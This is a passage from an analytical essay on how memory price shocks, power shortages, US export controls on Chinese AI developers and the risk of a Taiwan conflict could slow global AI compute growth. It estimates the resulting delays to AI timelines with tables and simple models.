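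A rise of this size is far outside the range that Farmer and Lafond's method would have given. With their DRAM data, the method forecasts that the log of the price will fall by 0.45 in a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. It rose by about 1.5, which is five standard deviations above that forecast and about four above a forecast of flat prices. DRAM prices have large, lasting booms and busts that a bell curve fitted to yearly changes does not capture, so this method probably gives price ranges for AI hardware that are too narrow.

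AI chip designers were already buying almost all HBM, and sales of AI chips kept growing rapidly, so HBM output must have grown. Nvidia's two main AI systems of 2025 have nearly the same amount of memory per unit of computing speed, which suggests that HBM has to grow roughly in step with compute. Total DRAM shipments rose only 4%, so much of the extra HBM must have come at the expense of ordinary memory. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics were increasingly struggling to absorb higher memory prices. Over a year, then, AI companies could get more HBM by outbidding other memory buyers for the capacity to make it.

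Memory now makes up a larger share of an AI chip's cost. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Nvidia's GB300 system has 20.7 terabytes of HBM across 72 chips, or about 2,300 gigabits per chip (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). A chip with that much HBM4 would contain $6,900 to $12,700 worth of memory. If it sold for $40,000, memory would be 17% to 32% of the price, compared with roughly a tenth in the earlier illustration.

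The two ends of that range differ by about $5,800. If Nvidia passed all of that on to buyers, a chip would cost 14% more and a fixed budget would buy 13% less compute. For a developer whose compute grows 4x a year, that would be a delay of about five weeks.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives a more alarming forecast for total memory spending. It estimated in August that memory and flash storage would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing 50% between the two years. If total spending in 2026 is 100, the amount left for processors, buildings and power equipment would fall from 53 to 48, or about 9%. Even if the cost of computing hardware fell as fast as Dean expects, this smaller budget would allow compute additions to grow only about 1.2x, half the recent rate.

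That outcome seems unlikely. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google and others design and make their AI chips, told investors in September that its AI business could double in 2027. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that in November TrendForce cut its forecasts of 2027 memory revenue and predicted a surplus of flash storage. Still, the August figures show how a price shock could slow compute growth even if no chip supply is lost. Cloud companies were already close to their spending limits. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five largest would spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than they earned in operating cash.

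Suppliers and analysts disagree about when the shortage will ease:

| Who | When they expect relief |
|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | Prices level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028 |
| Intel's chief executive | No relief until 2028 |
| SK Hynix's chief executive | Demand still ahead of supply in 2030 |

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports the TrendForce forecast for 2028. TrendForce's quarterly estimates for 2027 imply that ordinary DRAM will end the year 8% to 31% more expensive than at the end of 2026, so "levelling off" means staying near a very high price. Some industry sources are more pessimistic and expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). Manufacturers also have an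 incentive to predict a long shortage, because it helps them sell long-term contracts at today's prices.

### Sites and power

In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named both electricity and helium as bottlenecks (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). By September there was evidence that power and buildings were holding back chip sales. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company could ship significantly more AI chips than it was forecasting, but that customers did not have enough data centre sites ready (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Broadcom was working with investment companies to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, two thirds of the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026.

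The largest data centres have kept growing quickly. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record power capacity at a single data centre has grown 2.3x a year, doubling every ten months, while the record computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. Dividing these growth rates gives a 1.4x yearly gain in computing per watt, slightly better than the 1.28x that Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024.

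These records are weak evidence about delays elsewhere, because only a site whose owner managed to get power can set one. They are also growing more slowly than the largest training runs, which grow 4x a year. To keep up that pace on one site, developers have to devote a growing share of it to a single run or train for longer.

Chip sales figures also do not reflect power delays. Epoch AI's price-performance data count chips sold in each quarter, whether or not they are running. If installation took two quarters instead of one, about 25% less compute would have been running at the end of 2025, but a permanent extra quarter of waiting would delay AI by only three months. Compute growth would slow only if the wait kept getting longer. Broadcom's statement suggests that site shortages have begun to reduce sales too, in which case the sales figures will reflect part of the problem.

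### What happened to compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. That slowdown came well before the war and the worst of the memory shortage, so neither can have caused it. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the difference is not statistically significant. It may also reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

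If additions grow 2.5x a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. About 13 million H100-equivalents were added in 2025, so the trend implies about 33 million more in 2026. That would bring the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives similar growth of 2.6x over the latest year. In January, Epoch AI had put average annual growth since 2022 at 3.3x.

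Google's chip supply grew faster. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer TPUs are more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Production of those chips began after Ras Laffan had closed, and it requires HBM and advanced packaging as well as helium. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was up 221% on a year earlier, and the company expected an even larger rise in the fourth quarter.

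Epoch AI's April prediction that the war would not derail the compute buildout has so far been right. It also predicted that higher energy costs could stop some planned data centres in Europe and Asia, but it is too early to check this because a project cancelled in spring 2026 would not reduce capacity until 2027 or 2028. The same is true of any postponed fab or memory plant.

The sales data could also miss a short disruption. For some chips, Epoch AI has only yearly or half-yearly totals, which it spreads evenly across the quarters, so a bad month would not show up. But a loss that short would barely affect timelines. If chipmakers had lost 10% of a quarter's output in the summer, the world's stock of chips would have been about 2% smaller, a delay of roughly a week.

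A more important unknown is how fast compute would have grown without the shortages. Customers were competing for every chip, so suppliers could grow 2.5x a year and still fall well short of demand. If additions would otherwise have tripled each year, one year of 2.5x growth would leave them 17% lower, or about two months behind. Three such years would leave them about six months behind. Nobody can observe how fast compute would have grown without the shortages, so steady growth in 2026 is good evidence that the shocks did not stop the buildout, but not that they did not slow it.

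Booming demand also made the shocks easier to withstand, because AI companies had enough money to pay much higher prices for memory and helium. In a recession, or after a loss of confidence in AI, the same disruptions could have come when buyers were already cutting their orders.

### The compute crunch

Epoch AI warned in May that demand for computing to run AI models was likely to outgrow supply, which it called a "compute crunch". It estimated how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large openly available model. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

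A model reads a request and then writes its answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed usually limits the reading, while how fast HBM can deliver data limits the writing. Epoch AI calculated the time for both stages and adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark runs. It found that the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second when answering requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second when requests had 128,000 tokens. AI agents often work with long requests, so they need far more hardware for each token they write.

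Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The range is wide partly because it had to infer demand from indirect figures, such as Google's traffic and how much software engineers at large companies use AI. The highest estimate was a fifth of the supply for short requests and eight times the supply for the longest ones.

The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Demand appeared to be growing about 10x a year and capacity 3.4x. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise about 2.9x a year, and a fivefold surplus would last about 18 months. By November, Epoch AI had found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6x. If capacity kept growing at 4.6x a year, the same surplus would last about two years.

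Some signs of the crunch had appeared earlier, including the 30% rise in chip rental prices at the start of the year and some employers' limits on how much AI their staff could use. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 a day. Epoch AI expects rationing to happen mostly through rising prices, with customers who can pay getting the newest models and everyone else moving to smaller ones. Smaller models are improving quickly, so those users may not notice much loss.

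Leading developers are still getting a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion, and estimates that its compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Part of that growth pays for higher prices, but both companies are increasing their spending faster than the world is adding compute.

The crunch affects timelines mainly through how developers divide those chips between customers and researchers. Serving paying customers brings in the revenue to buy next year's hardware, but it uses chips that researchers could use now. Researchers also need more of this capacity. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. A developer that loses part of its supply in such a market will find little idle capacity to rent and will have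 to turn away customers or give its researchers less compute.

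## Export controls as a test of restricted hardware

The shortages of 2026 raised prices for every AI developer, but those with enough money could still buy chips. Chinese developers have faced a stricter limit on the chips they can buy since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. No other country's developers have worked with restricted hardware for so long, so their progress is the closest thing to a test of a lasting quantity shock.

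### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule limited chips' arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with nearly full arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and sold them until the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. The department required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese companies could not order it until months later, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote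 Access* (2026) describes the latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that rents Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. They also need one to supply buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

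### How much compute Chinese developers have

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.3 million |
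| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

In a companion article, another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, though the second concedes that they could both be wrong. The total is about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

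Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts chips by where they end up, puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China, and the United States' share at 72%. Ten per cent of 20 million chips is 2 million, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China. This agreement is weaker support than a match between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

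The deficit is larger at the biggest sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Chinese developers who use Huawei's chips therefore face a price shock as well as a shortage.

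### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers made every model at the top of the index, and Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the leading American models by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. That is less than the seven-month gap for Chinese models, but it doesn't mean the Chinese gap has shrunk. The four-month figure covers a later period and a different group of models, which includes American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

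Government testers have produced similar numbers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only open-weight models and only their skill at cyberattacks. It puts that gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it did about as well on three new test networks as a model Anthropic released in June.

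### What gap the deficit predicts

Suppose a follower always has the same fraction of the leader's compute, and both grow 4x a year. If the follower has to discover all its methods itself, the proportionality model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that it is now where the leader was when the leader had that much compute. The lag is

years behind = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(4)

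If the follower can copy every method immediately, it lacks only the raw compute. The leader's effective compute has been growing 12x a year, 4x from more raw compute and 3x from better methods, so the lag is shorter because we divide by log(12) instead of log(4).

| Measure of the deficit | Ratio | Lag with no copying | Lag with full copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in use, including rented (everyone else against China) | 6x | 16 months | 9 months |
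| Compute located in each country | 7x | 17 months | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | 14x | 23 months | 13 months |
| Grok 4's training run against Qwen3-Max's | 33x | 30 months | 17 months |

The observed gap of roughly four to eight months is shorter than all of these predictions. A seven-month gap would correspond to a deficit of only 2.2x without copying. With full copying, the deficit would be 4.3x, which is not far from the national totals.

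The table's last row is the least reliable. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both training runs as speculative, and Grok 4 is a poor yardstick because GPT-5 scored higher on the index with about an eighth of the compute. Measured against GPT-5, the deficit is 4.4x and the predicted lags are 13 and 7 months. The national totals don't show how much compute each country's developers use for research. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. With fewer paying customers, they may be able to put a larger share of their chips into new models. Their low revenue also means they would probably have bought less compute than American companies even without export controls, so the controls can't be responsible for the whole deficit.

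### Why the gap could be smaller than predicted

Chinese companies bought about 200,000 A100s before the controls, about 240,000 A800s and H800s between the first two rounds, and some 1.5 million H20s after that. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it has fast memory and arguably runs trained models better than an H100 does, so totals in H100-equivalents understate how many users Chinese companies can serve.

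Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute there. One calculation started with indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach 530,000. Another used the number of black-market sellers and the size of their deals to reach 700,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the world average of about 1,500 watts of data-centre power per H100-equivalent, that would be about a million H100-equivalents.

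The deficits in the table already account for all these chips, at least approximately, so the chips can't explain why the gap is shorter than the table predicts. But the controls took away much less hardware than the rules suggest, because during the four years of restrictions there were several legal ways to buy Nvidia chips and a large illegal one.

**Rented foreign compute** is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, Chinese developers would have about as much compute as everyone else combined, and there would be no deficit to test. But that figure is a ceiling based on how many chips American cloud companies have left after serving American labs, and Chinese companies are very unlikely to be renting nearly all of them.

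ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips abroad, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection seems weak, because a training run needs fast connections between its own chips, and a developer in Beijing can start and monitor a run in Malaysia over an ordinary link.

The November rule may be a cleaner test than any before it. If Chinese developers lost all 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents, their compute would fall by 36%, a delay of about four months at 4x growth. They would also lose future growth. In October, before the rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that rented compute would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule has delayed or cancelled, and it thinks Chinese labs may move training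 back to China and run finished models abroad.

Chinese developers can read the same papers as everyone else. The advances behind most of the measured progress up to 2023, including the Transformer, were free for anyone to use. Followers also learn which expensive ideas worked and can skip the ones that failed. This may be why final training runs take a larger share of research and development compute at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI.

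Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This could shorten the gap below even the full-copying prediction, because the follower gains some of what the leader's compute produced as well as the leader's methods. The size of this effect is hard to establish. Based on the table's two columns, copying methods alone could take about seven months off the lag from the national deficit. Distillation would then have to explain only the two or three months between the full-copying prediction and the average observed gap.

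Published benchmarks can make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers choose which results to publish and can train for public tests. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Within days, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on cyberattack skills, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI likewise found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker in private tests than in DeepSeek's own report.

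Benchmarks that flatter Chinese models explain why some comparisons find near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models, taken from Stanford's AI Index. But these benchmarks explain little of the discrepancy between the measured gap and the gap predicted from compute. CAISI's private tests gave a gap of eight months, only one month more than Epoch AI's average, even though CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in finding Chinese models weak.

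### Little effect or a delayed effect

The evidence so far can support the view that hardware limits matter little. After four years of controls, Chinese models remain less than a year behind, and on cyberattack tasks the open-weight gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. Chinese developers may also be learning to manage without foreign chips. Meituan, a delivery company, reports that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

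The shortage may instead have barely started. More than 90% of about 130 notable Chinese language models released up to 2024 were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's chips also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its main 2025 chip, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles in 2026.

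Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and that its share could stay around 1% through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM. By 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 100 times. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would leave Huawei at only 11% of Nvidia's output.

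Those figures imply that China will struggle to keep its 10% of the world's compute. If the world stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, China would need to add about 3.3 million that year to keep that share. Huawei's output plus a proportional amount from other Chinese chipmakers would supply roughly 1.1 million. The remaining 2.2 million would be over three times Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China up to 2025. Legal imports of H200s could fill the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. It expects China's shortage to worsen without such imports.

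The delayed reading fits the hardware data better, because the deficit was smaller and the controls looser than four years of rules would suggest. But it implies that the capability gap will widen, and the tests don't clearly show that yet. If Chinese compute grew 2x a year while American compute grew 4x, the gap would widen by six months a year without copying and by about three months a year with full copying. One year of widening would be hard to distinguish from the gap's usual movement between four and 14 months, but three years would be obvious.

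### Why leaders might fare worse

If a shock left the leading developers with a sevenfold shortage of compute, the 17-month delay in the no-copying column would be a better guide than the seven months suggested by China's record. The leading developers have nobody ahead of them to copy, and they could not rely on distillation, which requires a stronger model that somebody else has trained.

The Chinese figures also measure the lag behind a frontier that kept moving at full speed, so they don't show how fast the frontier would move with less hardware. If a shock slowed American developers and Chinese developers kept copying them, the gap could stay at seven months while AI progress everywhere slowed sharply.

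Chinese companies also coped with the controls because chips were still plentiful elsewhere. They rented them in Malaysia, bought them through front companies and stockpiled them before each new rule. A fall in world production would close most of those routes at once and might come without warning.

Leaders can cut more of the computing that serves customers before they have to cut research, and they have stronger AI systems to do some of that research. Both advantages could make their delay shorter than the no-copying prediction, at least for a while.

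China's experience is most relevant to a shock that affects one American developer but not its rivals. A company that lost a large data centre could rent chips, hire people who knew its competitors' methods and read what those competitors published. It would probably fall behind by months, and the date at which any company first reached a given milestone might hardly change.

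## The risk of a conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade that stopped exports from Taiwan would affect every AI developer at once, unlike export controls, which Chinese developers got around because chips were still plentiful elsewhere. TSMC has lost days of output to earthquakes in Taiwan, but it could lose years of output in a conflict. To account for this risk, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a conflict is each year and how long it would delay AI.

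### How likely a conflict is

For years American officials treated 2027 as the danger year, because they believed Xi Jinping had told China's military to be ready by then to take Taiwan by force. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in October, reports that they now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Corruption investigations have left only two active members on the seven-seat commission that runs the Chinese military. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If the ruling party wins again, the officials expect the danger to rise, and one expects that to happen in 2028.

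Poor military readiness may not stop China from attacking Taiwan. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, points out that China sent light infantry against American forces in Korea in 1950 and fought India in 1962 just after a famine. But it expects Xi to hold off in the coming years unless Taiwan crosses one of Beijing's red lines, for example by declaring independence. According to The Daily Signal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026), some of President Trump's advisers were more worried after his May summit with Xi, and reportedly feared that China might move against Taiwan within five years, before America's chip supply was ready. A national security expert interviewed for the article rejected that view.

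Surveys of experts appear to contradict each other. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 447 respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier. But in early 2025, Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, asked 51 experts about "a Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years". About 85% called it unlikely or very unlikely, and *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) reports that none called it very likely.

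The difference in time span explains part of the gap. Someone who thinks the chance of an attack over ten years is 50%, with the same risk each year, should put the chance over five years at 29%, and could answer "yes" to the ten-year survey and "unlikely" to the five-year one. The 70% is the share of respondents who expect an attack, not the probability of one. If all 447 thought an attack was 55% likely, the survey result would be 100%.

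Forecasting platforms collect probabilities directly. By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on Metaculus. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks a contract on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money. The last column of the table converts each probability p to a constant yearly chance, 1 − (1 − p)^(1/years).

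| Platform | Event | Date of figure | Probability | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | November 2025 | 13% | 3% |
| Polymarket | Offensive to take any inhabited part of Taiwan's territory by the end of 2027 | July 2026 | 13% | 9% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | May 2026 | 32% | 10% |
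| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | November 2025 | 70% | 12% |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, cited Manifold prediction markets that put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly. The Metaculus forecasters' estimate for nearly the same period was less than half the 22% figure.

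Play-money prices can stay wrong for a long time. Manifold's currency has no cash value, so someone who understands the Chinese military has little reason to correct a bad price. A bet against an invasion before 2030 also ties up the stake until then. Real-money markets have a milder form of this problem. On Polymarket, a bet against invasion cost 87 cents in July and would pay a dollar 17 months later. If the stake earned no interest, an investor who could make 4% a year elsewhere would take that bet only if she thought the chance of invasion was below 8%. The market's 13% price for an invasion is therefore compatible with well-informed investors believing the chance is 8%.

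The Polymarket contract has other weaknesses as a guide to chip supply. It would pay out if China seized a small inhabited island near its own coast, which could happen without disrupting any fab. Trading was also thin, at about $16,400 in the day before Orrery's figure.

A blockade of Taiwan is probably more likely than an invasion. In a January 2024 survey of American and Taiwanese experts by Lin, Hart and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), most respondents thought a blockade or a more limited quarantine was more likely than an invasion over the next five years. CSIS's *Report Launch* presents a blockade war game that it ran 26 times. The game starts with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for Taiwan.

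The estimates for blockades are weaker evidence than those for invasion. Only 90 people had answered the Metaculus question, and they may have disagreed about what counts as "full-scale". In a November 2025 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), experts gave a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at least an even chance. But they said the same of 28 of the 30 conflicts on their list, and a crisis would not necessarily stop trade.

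The relevant risk for AI is a conflict that stops chip exports for a long time. If a blockade has a 12% chance of starting in a given year, and one blockade in four cuts off exports for a year or more, the yearly chance of such a cutoff is 3%. The one-in-four figure is a guess, and the risk of a long invasion would add to the 3%.

### How much production would stop

The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2025) cites a 2023 US International Trade Commission working paper, which estimated that a major disruption to Taiwan's chip industry would raise the US price of logic chips by 59%. Logic chips compute rather than store data. If AI chip prices rose by the same amount, a fixed budget would buy 37% less compute, and a developer whose compute grows 4x a year would fall four months behind.

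That calculation greatly understates the danger to AI, because the 59% applies to logic chips in general, including older designs that many countries can make. Taiwan produces 18% of the world's semiconductors but has 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips, so a conflict would mostly be a quantity shock for those chips.

Some leading-edge chips are now made outside Taiwan. ITIF told a government inquiry into chip imports that the United States made virtually no chips at 10 nanometres or smaller in 2022. California Insider has since counted two American fabs making 5-nanometre chips, one owned by TSMC and one by Samsung, with three more TSMC plants on the way. Intel also has American fabs. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Testimony* (2025) describes the return of chipmaking to the United States as "progressing well" but says it needs sustained, long-term investment.

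The advanced chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan could matter more than its small share suggests, because AI used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025. The share outside Taiwan was about 8% in 2022 and has probably risen since. Even at 8%, AI chip designers would get two thirds as many wafers as they used in 2025 if they outbid everyone else for all of that capacity.

In practice they would keep much less. AI's demand for wafers has grown since 2025, so the same 8% would cover a smaller part of it. Engineers have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before Samsung or Intel can make it, which takes many months. TSMC also does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so wafers from Arizona could pile up with no plant to package them.

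The table gives the resulting delay in years for the earlier example of a chip stock that normally grows 2.5x a year, assuming that at most a tenth of normal production survives.

| Production that survives | After 20 months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| A tenth, with no growth | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| A tenth, growing 2.5x a year | 1.3 | 2.4 |

In the middle row, annual additions are a tenth of the normal first-year figure, which is 1.5 times the starting stock. The stock therefore grows by 0.15 times its starting level each year and reaches 1.75 times that level after five years, which would normally take about seven months. In the last row, the delay cannot exceed log(10) ÷ log(2.5) = 2.5 years, however long the conflict lasts, because the world falls no further behind once the surviving producers are growing at the old rate. They would struggle to grow that fast, since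 a new cutting-edge fab takes four or five years to build.

Any estimate is weakest on how long the loss of Taiwan's chip output would last. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor output falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Samsung or Intel could conceivably match TSMC's technology in 20 months, but they would still have to build the fabs to match its volume. The 15-year figure seems to require much more than the loss of Taiwan, such as the collapse of the trade in chipmaking machines.

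The effect on AI timelines would depend heavily on whether the fabs survive. According to the LessWrong post, a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing, and China would be unlikely to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers afterwards. However, China could use a blockade to force concessions, such as looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. Undamaged plants might then resume exports within months, in which case American developers would face a short delay and Chinese developers would benefit.

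The leading AI companies could delay the loss for perhaps a year by taking chips from other users, so a developer close to a milestone when the conflict began might still reach it on time.

### Putting the risk into a timeline

If the yearly chance of a conflict is h, the chance that one starts within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

The risk to a forecast depends heavily on how far off its milestone is. With an illustrative annual conflict probability, h, of 3%, the chance of a conflict before the milestone is 6% if the milestone is two years away, 14% if it is five years away and 37% if it is fifteen years away.

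Forecasts give a spread of dates rather than a single one, so the next step is to work out what the conflict does to the whole spread. Suppose that without a conflict the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives, and that a conflict beforehand adds five years. For any year t,

P(arrived by t) = P(arrives by t with no conflict first) + P(would have arrived by t − 5, but a conflict came first)

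Here are the results with a 3% yearly chance, all in years from now:

| Median without the risk | Median with it | 90% date without the risk | 90% date with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 5.0 | 5.6 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| 15.0 | 16.9 | 49.8 | 53.9 |

The 90% date is the date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of having arrived. Including the risk of a conflict over Taiwan moves the nearest forecast's median by a month and its 90% date by 17 months. It moves the five-year forecast's median by less than seven months and its 90% date by more than two years. Leaving out this risk therefore causes little error for someone who publishes only a short median, but much more for someone who publishes a range.

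The results are sensitive to the yearly chance. At 10%, the rate implied by Manifold's price, the median moves from five years to 7.3. That would be right only if every invasion stopped chip production long enough to delay timelines by five years, and if Manifold's price were not too high. But a forecaster who accepts the Metaculus blockade estimate and expects most blockades to be long would get a similar answer.

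The yearly chance may also vary. If the American officials are right, it is low in 2027 and rises afterwards. If it is 1% in 2027 and 5% in each later year, the chance of a conflict before a milestone at the end of 2028 is still 6%. The chance is 19% for a milestone five years away and 52% for one fifteen years away. A low risk in 2027 therefore matters mainly to forecasters who expect the milestone very soon.

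According to the LessWrong post, forecasters whose models leave out wars should estimate how likely the excluded events are. They need only give a yearly probability and the length of the delay an event would cause, and readers who disagree with either number can substitute their own.

### Multiplying separate risks

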